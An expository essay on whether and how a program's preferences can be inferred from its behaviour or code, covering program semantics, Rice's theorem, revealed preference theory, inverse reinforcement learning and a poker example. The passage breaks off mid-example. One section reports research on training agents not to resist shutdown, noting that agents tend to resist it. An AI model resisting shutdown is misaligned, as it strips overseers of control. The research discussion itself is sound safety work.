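# What a Program Wants and What It Does

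## What does it mean to ask what a program wants?

To say that a program wants something is to attribute a preference to it, an ordering of alternatives as better or worse from the program's point of view. People make such remarks all the time (a chess program "wants" to keep its queen), usually without settling what would make them true. Philosophers of mind, economists and researchers on artificial intelligence have each had reason to settle it, and their answers conflict. Two programs of one line each are enough to bring out the conflict:

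```
values = {"apple": 3, "pear": 2}; return max(values, key=values.get)
return "apple"
```

The upper line (the ranking program) stores a number for each fruit and returns the fruit with the higher number. The lower line (the constant program) returns "apple". Neither takes any input, so both always return "apple". Do they want the same thing?

One reason to answer no is that the ranking program contains something that looks like a reason for its output. If the pear's number is raised to 4, the output changes to "pear", whereas the constant program has no numbers to raise. But there is also a reason to answer yes. A good compiler (the software that turns source code into instructions a machine can execute) may detect that the two stored numbers never change, do the comparison in advance, and replace the ranking program with the constant one. Few programmers would think anything important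 had been lost. If the ranking program did want apples, then either the compiler has removed a want or the want was never in the stored numbers.

### The text of a program and what it computes

Source code is the text of a program. For a trained neural network, the counterpart is its code plus its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. A program's strategy is the complete map from its possible inputs to its outputs, regardless of what source code produces it. Machine-learning researchers call this a "policy". The two fruit programs take no input, so their strategy has a single entry, "apple". A program that received a list of the fruit in stock would have an entry for each possible list, such as apples and pears, pears alone, or no fruit.

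Each program computes one strategy, but infinitely many programs compute the same one. A program could store 300 and −7 in place of 3 and 2, add a plum with the value 1, or multiply two large numbers and discard the result before returning "apple". The multiplication might measurably increase the running time, but running time is not part of the strategy as defined here. Someone who has the program's text can in principle find its strategy by running it, but cannot recover the text from the strategy alone.

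Computer scientists usually use the semantics, or meaning, of a program to refer to what it computes rather than how it is written. *Toward a Mathematical Semantics for Computer Languages* (Scott and Strachey, 1971) explains the idea with binary numerals. A numeral is a string of symbols that stands for a number, and four rules determine which number: "0" stands for zero, "1" stands for one, adding a 0 to the end of a numeral doubles its number, and adding a 1 to the end doubles it and adds one. Reading 1101 from the left therefore gives 1, 3, 6 and 13. The numeral 001101 also stands for 13. The paper treats the commands of a programming language in the same way. The meaning of a command is a function from the machine's state before the command runs to its state afterward. A mathematical function is only a pairing of arguments with values, so two functions that agree on every argument are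 the same function, even if they are written differently. By this standard, the ranking program and the constant program have the same meaning.

That would settle what the two programs want if wanting were a matter of meaning in this sense. But Scott and Strachey's approach, denotational semantics, has a rival in operational semantics, which explains a program through the rules for evaluating it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, operational semantics often draws finer distinctions between programs, and practitioners treat it as more fundamental. How fine the distinctions are depends on how much of the evaluation the rules record. If they relate a program only to its final value, the two fruit programs still count as equal. If they list every step, a comparison of 3 with 2 appears in only one program's list. So computer science does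 not force anyone to conclude that only sameness of output counts.

### What no general method can decide

No general method can always find out what a program computes by studying its text. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that this is so even for the halting problem, the very basic problem of determining whether a given program will finish or run for ever on a given input. If a method always answered correctly, somebody could write a contrary program that takes the text of a program and applies the method to that program running on its own text. The contrary program then runs for ever if the method's answer is "finishes", and stops if the answer is "runs for ever". When the contrary program is given its own text as input, whichever answer the method returns is wrong.

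In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to nearly every question about what programs compute. Rice's theorem states that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and is non-trivial (some programs have it and others lack it), then no general method can decide for every program whether it has that property. Returning "apple" is one such property. Given any program that may or may not halt, we can write a new program that runs it, discards its output, and then returns "apple". The new program returns "apple" if and only if the original halts. A method that could always tell whether a program returns "apple" would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

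The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still work out what some individual programs do. Anyone who reads the two fruit programs, for example, can see what they return. Programmers can also write in restricted forms that make proofs possible, or accept a checker that errs only on the side of caution. The theorem does not apply to properties of the text itself, such as whether the source code contains a table of numbers, which a simple search can establish.

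If a program's preference depends only on its strategy, and some programs prefer apples to pears while others do not, then Rice's theorem applies to "prefers apples to pears", and no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has that preference. If preference also depends on the program's text, the theorem does not directly apply, though that does not make detection easy. Either way, there may still be a fact about what a program prefers. Any given program either halts or does not, even though no procedure can determine which for every program. Vladimir Nesov compares preference with program meaning in this respect in the discussion under *The problem of pseudofriendliness*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

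### Preference and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to an agent, comparative because it ranks one thing against another, unlike calling something "good", and an evaluation because it concerns what is better rather than what is true.

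Decision theorists usually add two conditions. Completeness requires that for any two options the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. Transitivity requires that if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, it also ranks C at least as high as A. The standard argument for transitivity concerns a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each improvement. She arrives at the shop with A and swaps it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the stamp she came with and is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can start again. (The argument does assume that she will go on paying whatever trades she has already made.)

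A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. For a finite set of options, a utility function can represent an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. This function represents only the order of the options, so 300 and −7 would serve the ranking program as well as 3 and 2. The sizes of the gaps between the numbers have meaning only if the preferences also cover gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and who is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok must be 3/4. Values of 1, 4 and 5 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff would work equally well, because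 stretching or shifting the whole scale doesn't change the preferences it represents. The ranking program never faces a gamble, so the one-unit gap between its two numbers has no meaning.

A utility function in this sense describes an ordering, and a theorist can write one for a chooser that contains no numbers. For example, "apple 1, pear 0" fits the constant program. A stored table doesn't become a utility function just because someone labelled it "values". If someone renamed it "prices", the ranking program would run as before, but it would look like a program for finding the most expensive fruit.

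Theorists disagree about what a preference ordering represents. Some economists, under the name of revealed preference, treat preferences as merely representing choices or dispositions to choose. Preferences are then automatically complete, provided that the chooser must always choose something. Most philosophers and decision theorists, according to the same entry, take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice and is distinct from it, so an agent may have no view about two options and still pick one. The constant program easily fits the economists' reading, but it is hard to see what in it could count as a judgment.

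### Four things that "want" can refer to

The question is difficult partly because "want" covers several things that usually occur together in people but don't have to in programs. Sometimes the word refers to what a system does, as when someone watches a vacuum cleaner bump against a door and says it wants to get out.

What a program wants can also mean what it says it wants. The fruit programs say nothing about themselves, but it would take only one more instruction to make one print "I want a pear" and then return "apple". Nobody would treat the printed sentence as strong evidence of what the program wants. It is much more tempting to trust such a sentence from a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of human writing, because its sentences are fluent and respond to questions. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers the objection that such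 outputs do not in general reflect stable inner states that work as beliefs. It replies that a system whose algorithm only minimises a numerical measure of error may still have acquired belief-like states as a by-product. That seems right, but it supports the existence of such states without showing whether the system's sentences report them.

What a program wants can also mean whatever inside it steers its choices. The same paper defines desires as representations of a target state, rankings of such states, or assignments of utility to them. On a generous reading, the ranking program's table fits this definition, and nothing in the constant program does. When Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, they treat internal representations and dispositions to act separately. The fruit programs illustrate a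 reason to do so, since they have the same disposition but different internals.

Finally, "want" can refer to what a system would endorse on reflection. A smoker reaches for a cigarette and craves it, but on a calm morning she would gladly be rid of the craving. Whether her action, her craving or her reflective judgment shows what she really wants is an old question, and many people would choose the judgment. This sense does not obviously apply to the fruit programs, since neither can reflect. An observer could imagine an improved version of the ranking program that reconsiders its numbers, but the observer would have to decide what counts as an improvement, and that decision alone may determine what the improved program endorses.

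These distinctions became practically important in work on Friendly AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term, and in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) he used it for the production of actions that benefit people and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and perhaps far beyond human ability. He defined the aim by outward behaviour and did not tie it to any one inner design. But nobody can list the right action for every situation in advance, so the designers have to supply goals from which the system can work out its actions, and those goals have to reflect what people want. Copying what people do will not achieve this. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want as few accidents as possible and disagree only about which side is safer, so a system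 that copied either party's driving could miss the aim they share. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) revised the target towards what people would endorse on reflection, roughly what they would wish for if they knew more and thought faster. Muehlhauser and a co-author, discussing the proposal to make an AI want what people want, argued that human values are complex and hard to specify. The designers therefore had to ask what it means to want something both for the people whose preferences they hoped to pass on and for the machine that was supposed to receive them.

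### Behaviour, inner workings or interpreter

One possibility is that a program's behaviour determines whether it prefers apples to pears. If so, programs with the same strategy want the same things, so either the ranking program and the constant program both want apples or neither does. This is close to dispositionalism, the philosophical view that beliefs and desires are dispositions to act. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that on some versions of dispositionalism, even a simple reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards, could have beliefs, as long as it responds to changes in its environment in ways that promote its goals. The Dexters and Sinisters are a reason for caution, because what they do depends on both their beliefs and their desires, and a strategy doesn't specify which part is due to which.

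Another view is that what a program wants depends on how it arrives at its output. This allows the ranking program to want apples while the constant program wants nothing. It also fits the idea that a preference should explain a choice. But defenders of this view have to specify which inner structures count, and the compiler and the table relabelled "prices" suggest that they cannot just search the source code for something that looks like a list of values.

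The remaining candidate is the interpreter. Interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs and desires if an observer can make good sense of it by attributing them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, emphasise that this view allows very simple creatures to have such attitudes and does not presuppose consciousness, sentience or intelligence. The obvious worry is that the view is too permissive. *AI Wellbeing* notes that on some versions thermometers would have beliefs and desires. It reports that interpretationists such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett reply that the attribution counts only where it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. Like the appeal to behaviour, interpretationism requires no particular inner structure, but it allows two observers to reach different and equally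 good readings of one program.

Philosophers of technology have had a similar argument about what artefacts are for. Suppose the author of the ranking program meant to give the pear the higher number but mistyped. If the program's function is whatever it actually does, it has not malfunctioned, and no artefact ever could. If its function comes from the intentions of designers and users, it has malfunctioned, but we then need to explain how the programmer's intention gives this line of code its function when the line returns "apple" regardless. Anyone who says a program's preference comes from the people who interpret it has to explain the same connection between mind and code.

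## Can we read a program's preferences off what it does?

If behaviour determines preference, a complete record of what a program does, or would do, should be enough to work out what it wants. Economists have long studied this idea, mostly for shoppers. In their method, called revealed preference, they assume that a chooser picks what it prefers, and they infer its preferences from its choices.

### Preferences as patterns in choice

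Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces the method to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 set out to rid economics of utility because economists widely regarded it as unmeasurable. Samuelson replaced it with restrictions on observable choices and tried to derive from them all the results of the existing preference-based theory of demand. He did not fully succeed, but Hendrik Houthakker completed the derivation in 1950 by adding further restrictions.

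The restrictions require a shopper's choices to be consistent with one another. Suppose apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and a shopper buys three apples for 6 when three pears would have cost 3. She could have bought the pears and kept some money, so on Samuelson's assumption she prefers the apples. The next week apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and she buys three pears for 6 when three apples would have cost 3, so now she seems to prefer the pears. If she always prefers more fruit to less, no ranking of baskets fits both purchases.

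In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to build a utility function from a finite list of purchases, when one exists. Write x(t) for the basket bought in week t and p(t) for that week's prices. The task is to find a utility U(t) for each basket and a positive number λ(t) for each week so that, for every two weeks s and t,

```
U(s) − U(t) ≤ λ(t) · p(t) · (x(s) − x(t))
```

If t is the week the shopper bought apples and s is the week they bought pears, the price term is 3 − 6 = −3, so the pears must have lower utility than the apples. Swapping the weeks gives −3 again, so the apples must have lower utility than the pears, and no numbers can satisfy both conditions. If the shopper had bought the cheaper fruit each week, both price terms would have been +3, and equal utilities would have worked. By Afriat's theorem, suitable numbers exist exactly when the purchases never contradict one another, directly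 or through a chain of other purchases.

A theorem of this kind is called a representation theorem. If the choices meet the conditions, the chooser behaves as if it were maximising some utility function, and economists can use that function to predict choices they have not observed. The theorem applies both to a shopper who consults a table of numbers and to one who acts from habit, so we cannot use it to tell the ranking program from the constant program.

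Some economists treat preferences as merely representing choices, a view that Dietrich and List (2016) call behaviourism in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. They defend the opposing view, mentalism, which holds that preferences, like electrons, are real even though nobody observes them directly.

### When choices depend on beliefs

Beck counts Amartya Sen and Daniel Hausman among the philosophers who have long opposed revealed preference. From Hausman, among others, he takes the objection that choice depends on belief as well as preference, which the Dexters and Sinisters illustrate. In another example, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because he mistook it for avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions about his next meal.

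The objection doesn't matter much for the two fruit programs, which have nothing resembling a belief, but it matters more for a delivery robot that keeps stopping at an empty lot. The robot may have an accurate map and prefer the lot, or it may be trying to reach a customer's house with an outdated map, and it would make the same stops in both cases.

A behaviourist can answer that beliefs are part of the circumstances of a choice, so that preferring falafel to kebab means choosing it when one believes it is falafel. Francesco Guala objects that this relies on the psychological notions the behaviourist set out to avoid. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of this objection. She still treats preference as choice, but between options as the agent sees them, and she allows beliefs only into the description of those options. According to Beck, Thoma's proposal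 requires the description to match what the agent believes about the options and to include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change the choice.

An example in Thoma (2021), *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, shows how much detail this requires. Thoma's flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, when she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. If the options are just "coffee" and "tea", her choices are inconsistent. She is not indifferent between the two, because on each day she would have made the same choice even if the flatmate had mislaid the drink she wanted. The inconsistency goes away once the options include the meeting, and a model that covers more mornings may also need to include how much coffee is left and whether she is in a hurry.

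Thoma counts this in favour of behaviourism. People have broad desires, such as a taste for coffee, but she sees little reason to think they also form an attitude to coffee on a day without meetings when there is plenty left. If decision theory needs preferences that detailed, it is safer to treat them as summaries of what people choose. Behaviourism also lets the theory apply to anything that chooses consistently, including rats and pigeons, whatever goes on inside it.

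Beck replies that Thoma's rule for describing options implicitly relies on motives. A feature changes what someone chooses only if she cares about it, so finding the features that matter means finding out what motivates her. He also argues that mentalists need not claim that anyone consciously forms such detailed attitudes. They can identify a preference with whatever mechanism plays the right causal role and leave its internal details open. The reply about motives seems right for people, since the evidence for what would change a person's choice usually comes from knowing what she cares about. With a program, an experimenter can vary the input and watch the output without any theory of motives. But the experimenter still has to decide which differences between inputs count as differences between options, and the preferences inferred from the program's behavior depend heavily on that decision.

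Critics also object that if preferring coffee just is choosing coffee, the preference cannot explain the choice, because it cannot have caused it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that causal explanation is the wrong standard, and that a preference can explain a choice by fitting it into a larger pattern. This is a respectable kind of explanation, but it is of limited use for predicting what a program will do outside the recorded pattern.

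### Training agents with a behavioural definition

Engineers sometimes need to know only the pattern of an agent's choices. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) aim to train AI agents that do not resist being shut down. They define an agent as preferring X to Y if and only if it would always choose X over Y, and as lacking a preference if and only if it would choose between them at random. They state that their claims are only about behaviour.

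A trajectory is one complete run of the agent, ending in shutdown. The researchers want an agent that has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. It should do its work well however long it has, without favouring a longer run. Under a mentalist definition of preference, somebody would have to establish whether a simple learning program has any attitude to being switched off. A behavioural definition avoids that question, because the researchers only have to make the agent choose at random between lengths, which they can reward.

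Their agents move around a small grid that contains coins worth 1, 2 and 3. A run ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The agent can reach the coin worth 2 in a short run, but needs a long run for the coin worth 3. An ordinary reward for coins teaches it to press the button nearly every time, which on the behavioural definition is a preference for longer runs. The researchers instead group the runs into series, and in run number i of a series a coin of value c earns

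```
λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m
```

Here N is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ is 0.9. Suppose that three of the first four runs were long and one was short. A long fifth run then earns 0.9 times c/m, and a short one earns about 1.11 times c/m. The agent cannot tell the runs apart, so it cannot alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that a strategy that maximises this reward chooses between lengths as randomly as possible and collects as much as possible at each length.

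Ten agents trained with each kind of reward, for 131,072 runs per agent. The measure of neutrality was the entropy of the choice between lengths, which in this grid is 1 when the agent picks each length half the time and 0 when it always picks the same one. Agents trained with the new reward averaged 0.99, and those trained with the ordinary reward averaged 0.20. The new-reward agents collected 90% of the value available at the length they had chosen, compared with 94% for the ordinary-reward agents, and they learned to do so about as quickly.

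No utility function over trajectories can represent the preferences that these agents are meant to have. The agent prefers a short run that collects the coin worth 2 to a short run that collects nothing, but it chooses at random between either of these and a long run. If random choice meant equal utility, both short runs would have the same utility as the long run, and therefore as each other, which contradicts the preference. The preferences are incomplete, and the design depends on this because earlier theorems about why agents tend to resist shutdown assume complete preferences.

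The definition is less useful to the researchers when they consider advanced agents in the wider world. Such agents would rarely choose between runs of known length and would instead face gambles, such as whether to give up something small to make an early shutdown less likely. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent without a preference between lengths would not make this trade, since that would be like deciding to settle a question by tossing a coin and then paying to bias the coin. They describe the argument as somewhat speculative, and its premises concern how advanced agents will treat gambles, which nobody can deduce from the agents' choices between fixed lengths. The experiments also used a lookup table instead of a neural network. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues later trained deep reinforcement learning agents with this kind of reward,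 and these also came close to the best possible scores on both measures, though still in gridworlds.

### Why any behaviour maximises something

The shopper who bought the more expensive fruit each week violated the consistency conditions, but we can easily write a utility function that she maximises. If we describe her options as "three apples in the week when apples cost 2" and "three pears in the week when pears cost 2", the contradiction disappears, because the two weeks no longer have an option in common. Thoma does the same thing when she adds the meeting to the description of the coffee, and the mathematics sets no limit on how much detail can be added.

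*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how to construct, for any strategy, a reward function that the strategy maximizes. If a strategy π takes action π(s) in state s, the reward function R_π gives 1 to π(s) in that state and 0 to every other action. A program that follows π therefore gets 1 at every step, the highest reward possible under R_π. The construction works for a chess program that always gives away its queen and for a brick, whose strategy is to do nothing.

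Every program maximises some utility function if any function is allowed, so we learn nothing about a program from the fact that it does. The brick maximises one too, but that doesn't mean it wants to lie still. R_π is the program's strategy written in another notation. We would have to know what the program does in every state before we could write R_π down, and we can't use it to predict anything the strategy doesn't already specify.

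The claim that an agent maximises a function has content once somebody has fixed what the function may depend on. For example, the shopper's two purchases refute the claim that she maximises a function of the fruit she takes home. Similarly, no function of whole trajectories fits the preferences Thornley and colleagues aim for, although a table that gives 0 to every move the agent sometimes makes, and −1 to every other move, would make its behaviour optimal. But the observer decides what the function may depend on, usually based on what people in general care about, such as fruit more than the prices on a particular Tuesday.

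### Splitting a strategy into a planner and a reward function

Preferences are harder to infer from behaviour when the chooser makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. Most methods assume that the person behaves optimally, apart from some random noise at most. But people also make systematic errors, so the machine has to work out both what the person wants and how the person turns wants into actions.

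They call whatever does the turning a planner. In mathematical terms a planner p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a strategy, and it includes all the chooser's biases, limits and false beliefs. (The robot's outdated map would belong to its planner.) A planner and a reward function are compatible with an observed strategy π if

```
p(R) = π
```

To isolate the problem, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π for every possible state and how the environment works, so the observer can learn nothing from further observation. The paper is about people, but the argument applies to any strategy, including a program's.

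Armstrong and Mindermann's opening theorem states that for every strategy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The one-line proof is to let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. If a program always returns "apple", it may want apples, or it may want pears and have a planner that produces apples regardless. The theorem also states that a given planner can be combined with some reward function to produce π, as long as π is among the strategies the planner can produce. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function and only a few planners. They see this as a case of David Hume's claim that no statement of what ought to be follows from statements of what is.

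A machine that serves the chooser has no strategy that is good enough whatever the chooser wants. This follows from a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved for a closely related problem. The regret of a strategy, for a given reward function, is the expected total reward of the best possible strategy minus its own. For every strategy, there is some reward function for which the regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any strategy and any reward function. Suppose a machine must serve either tea or coffee, and rewards run from −1 to 1. If it serves tea to somebody who rates tea −1 and coffee 1, its regret is 2, the maximum. If it tosses a coin, it gets 0 on average, so its regret is 1, half the maximum, whichever drink the person rates at 1. It can't guarantee a lower regret without knowing something about the person's tastes.

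### Three absurd explanations of one program

Consider a program that outputs "tea" in the morning and "coffee" in the evening. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three planner-reward pairs that fit any strategy, and call them degenerate. The indifferent pair combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with a planner that ignores it and returns the observed strategy. The greedy pair combines R_π, which here gives 1 for "tea" in the morning and "coffee" in the evening and 0 for any other output, with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The anti-greedy pair combines −R_π, which gives −1 for those same outputs and 0 for any other, with a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

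| Time and output | Indifferent pair | Greedy pair | Anti-greedy pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morning, tea (actual output) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Morning, coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evening, tea | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evening, coffee (actual output) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| What the planner does | Ignores the numbers | Takes the highest | Takes the lowest |

All three pairs produce tea in the morning and coffee in the evening. The program wants nothing under the indifferent reading, always gets exactly what it wants under the greedy reading, and always does what it wants least under the anti-greedy reading.

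Even sensible-looking explanations have opposites that fit the same behavior, so the problem isn't limited to the anti-greedy reading, which nobody would seriously propose for a person. One explanation of the drinks program is that it wants coffee at both times of day but makes a mistake every morning. Coffee is worth 1 and tea 0, and the planner takes the lower value in the morning and the higher value in the evening. The opposite explanation reverses the signs of the rewards and what the planner does at each time of day. Coffee is then worth −1 and tea 0, and the planner takes the higher value in the morning and the lower value in the evening. The output is again tea and then coffee, but the program now dislikes coffee and makes its mistake every evening. In general, if a planner p and a reward function R fit a strategy, so do −p and −R. The planner −p applies p to the negative of whatever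 reward function it receives, so when it receives −R, it applies p to R and produces the same strategy.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists also face endless theories that fit the same data, and they choose among them by preferring simpler ones. Perhaps the degenerate pairs are needlessly complicated, and Occam's razor would rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with the most general measure of simplicity they know, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object.

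The argument begins with the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. Applying its planner to its reward function gives the strategy π and takes very little extra code. Building any of the degenerate pairs from π takes only a little more. The indifferent pair needs an instruction to ignore the reward and a reward function that returns zero. The greedy pair needs a short test of whether an action matches π and a loop that finds the highest value. So each degenerate pair is at most a small constant longer than the simplest compatible pair. A pair and its sign-flipped version likewise differ in length by at most two negations.

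The proofs of these results assume a reasonable programming language, meaning one that can express steps such as "apply the planner" and "negate" briefly. Without that assumption, somebody could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for a particular person's true planner and reward function, while every other pair takes a million symbols. No accepted definition of a reasonable language exists. The bound "at most a small constant" is also weaker than it may sound, because the usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so ten bits make a difference of about a thousand to one. Such a difference is little help in choosing between a pair and its sign-flipped twin, because nothing suggests that the shorter one is more likely to be true.

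Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the explanation people would accept as reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so a simplicity prior would favour the absurd readings. They call this a conjecture, and their support for it is qualitative. One of their examples is anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect people's judgment. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to specify such effects for every kind of choice. They add that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals, and even with the order of the questions, so the observed strategy alone does not determine which explanation counts as reasonable. They also note that people have looked for a simple theory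 of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

These arguments are plausible for people but much weaker for the drinks program, where "it wants tea in the morning and coffee in the evening" is both reasonable and about as short as an explanation can be (it is the greedy pair). If the conjecture were false and the reasonable explanation were also among the simplest, Occam's razor would no longer count against that explanation. But it would still give us no good way to choose between the reasonable explanation, its sign-flipped version and the degenerate pairs.

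Other versions of the razor have the same difficulty. Counting running time as well as length does not help, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the strategy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that extends this to the other two pairs, provided that planners may read the code of a reward function. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward function is as simple as possible, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone still allows the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three, but a pair that combines the indifferent pair in half of the states with the greedy pair in the rest could still meet that requirement.

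### What the observer has to assume

People constantly guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. They propose finding a small set of such assumptions and building it into the machine, which would learn the rest from data, but they do not supply the set. An appendix uses a poker player to illustrate one possible approach, looking at the algorithm as well as the behaviour.

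The assumption matters in cases such as manipulation. Suppose an advertisement makes a woman buy something she would otherwise have ignored. One explanation that fits her behaviour is that she is always rational and wants the product once she has seen the advertisement. Another is that her wants never changed and the advertisement overrode them. Both explanations fit even a complete record of her strategy, because that strategy already includes what she does after seeing advertisements. A machine that assumes she is always rational could conclude that making her easy to please is a way of serving her.

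Researchers who study reward identifiability assume a planner and ask how much about the reward function remains unknown. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with infinite data. It characterises this ambiguity for several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories, and analyses how it affects later uses of the learned reward function.

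*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact results for three standard planners. One is the Boltzmann-rational planner, which takes each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so it takes better actions more often. If an observer knows that a program uses this planner and how noisy the planner is, the program's strategy determines its reward function up to two kinds of change.

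Two kinds of change to a reward function can leave a program's behaviour the same. The first, potential shaping, assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the factor by which the program discounts the future. Over a whole run the additions cancel out, except for a term for the starting state, which no action can affect. The second redistributes reward among an action's possible results while keeping the average the same. For example, a sure reward of 1 becomes 2 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. This doesn't affect behaviour while the coin stays fair. But if the program later applies what it has learned where the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the average reward is 1 under the original function and 1.8 under the changed one, so the program may act differently depending on which function it has.

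An observer can also determine preferences up to the same two changes if the program is a maximum causal entropy planner, another standard model of noisy choice. The observer learns much less from a perfectly optimal planner, even after seeing every action that is tied for best. Any change to the preferences that keeps the same actions optimal doesn't affect the behaviour, so the observer learns which actions are best but not by how much.

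A program that sometimes chooses the worse option reveals more about its preferences than one that never does. Suppose that a program outputs tea on 73% of mornings and coffee on 27%. If it is Boltzmann-rational with a noise parameter of 1, the difference in value is the logarithm of 73/27, so tea is worth about 1 more than coffee. If the program output tea every morning, we would learn only that tea is better. But the estimate from the 73% assumes that the program chooses the better option more often. An observer who assumes that it chooses the worse option more often can use the same formula and data to conclude that tea is worth about 1 less than coffee.

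## Can two programs that behave alike want different things?

An observer who sees only a program's outputs can explain them equally well by assuming the opposite wants and a planner adjusted to match. A programmer can also read the code. If two programs reach the same output by different steps, those steps may show that the programs want different things, as in the poker example in Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix.

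### Why Alice calls

Alice is playing Texas Hold'em against Bob. The five shared cards are the seven of hearts, the tens of clubs and spades, the queen of clubs and the king of diamonds. Alice holds the kings of clubs and hearts, which give her a full house of three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is one of the 990 pairs he could have, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice must call or fold, and the hand ends either way.

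She calls. Perhaps she wants Bob's money, has gone by the odds, and expects to win. Or perhaps she wants Bob, and would like to flatter him by letting him win a big pot. In that case she has gone by his manner and expects to lose. In this hand the reward for love is exactly the reward for money with the sign reversed, so the call fits both. Armstrong and Mindermann then suppose that Alice is running one of two algorithms:

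```
money:  P_win = card_estimate(Alice_cards, board)
        return "call" if P_win > 0.5 else "fold"

love:   P_win = player_estimate(Bob_behave)
        return "call" if P_win < 0.5 else "fold"
```

On the odds alone, P_win is 989/990, so the money program calls. If Bob's confidence lowers P_win to, say, 0.2, the love program also calls, because it calls when it expects to lose. The programs differ in how they estimate P_win and in the direction of the inequality. Armstrong's later post *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* varies these separately, which gives four programs.

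| Source of the estimate | Calls when P_win is high | Calls when P_win is low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cards | Calls, to win | Folds, to avoid winning |
| Bob's manner | Folds, to avoid losing | Calls, to lose |

Changing either the belief or the desire alone changes the action, but changing both restores the original action. This is the old difficulty that choice depends on belief as well as preference, except that here the belief and the desire are on separate lines of code.

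The two algorithms both make this call, but they would act differently in other situations. If Bob began to sweat, the love program would fold and the money program would still call. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge in a footnote that we could normally tell what a human Alice wants by watching her elsewhere, for instance when she knows what Bob holds. They add that we would be relying on many normative assumptions about people in doing so. Another of Armstrong's posts, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, sets those assumptions aside and describes an agent that prefers love but acts in every situation as the money-loving Alice would. Armstrong considers such an agent perfectly plausible, though it would not fit our idea of what humans are like.

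### Editing the fruit programs

The ranking program and the constant program are a better test than Alice because they have the same complete strategy. Only the ranking program stores a number for the pear, and raising that number from 2 to 5 changes its output. This edit changes the program itself, not its input, so even a complete record of what the two programs do would not include this difference.

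Replacing the word "apple" with "pear" changes the constant program's output too, but before that edit the program contains nothing that corresponds to the pear. The ranking program includes the pear as a rejected alternative, and its output depends on how the pear's number compares with the apple's. Raising the pear's number from 2 to 2.5 doesn't change the output. If a preference is a comparative evaluation, the ranking program has at least the right kind of structure for one.

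Now replace the ranking program with a table of its own answers. With no input the table has a single entry, "apple", which makes it the constant program again. A version that chooses from the fruit in stock is more informative:

```
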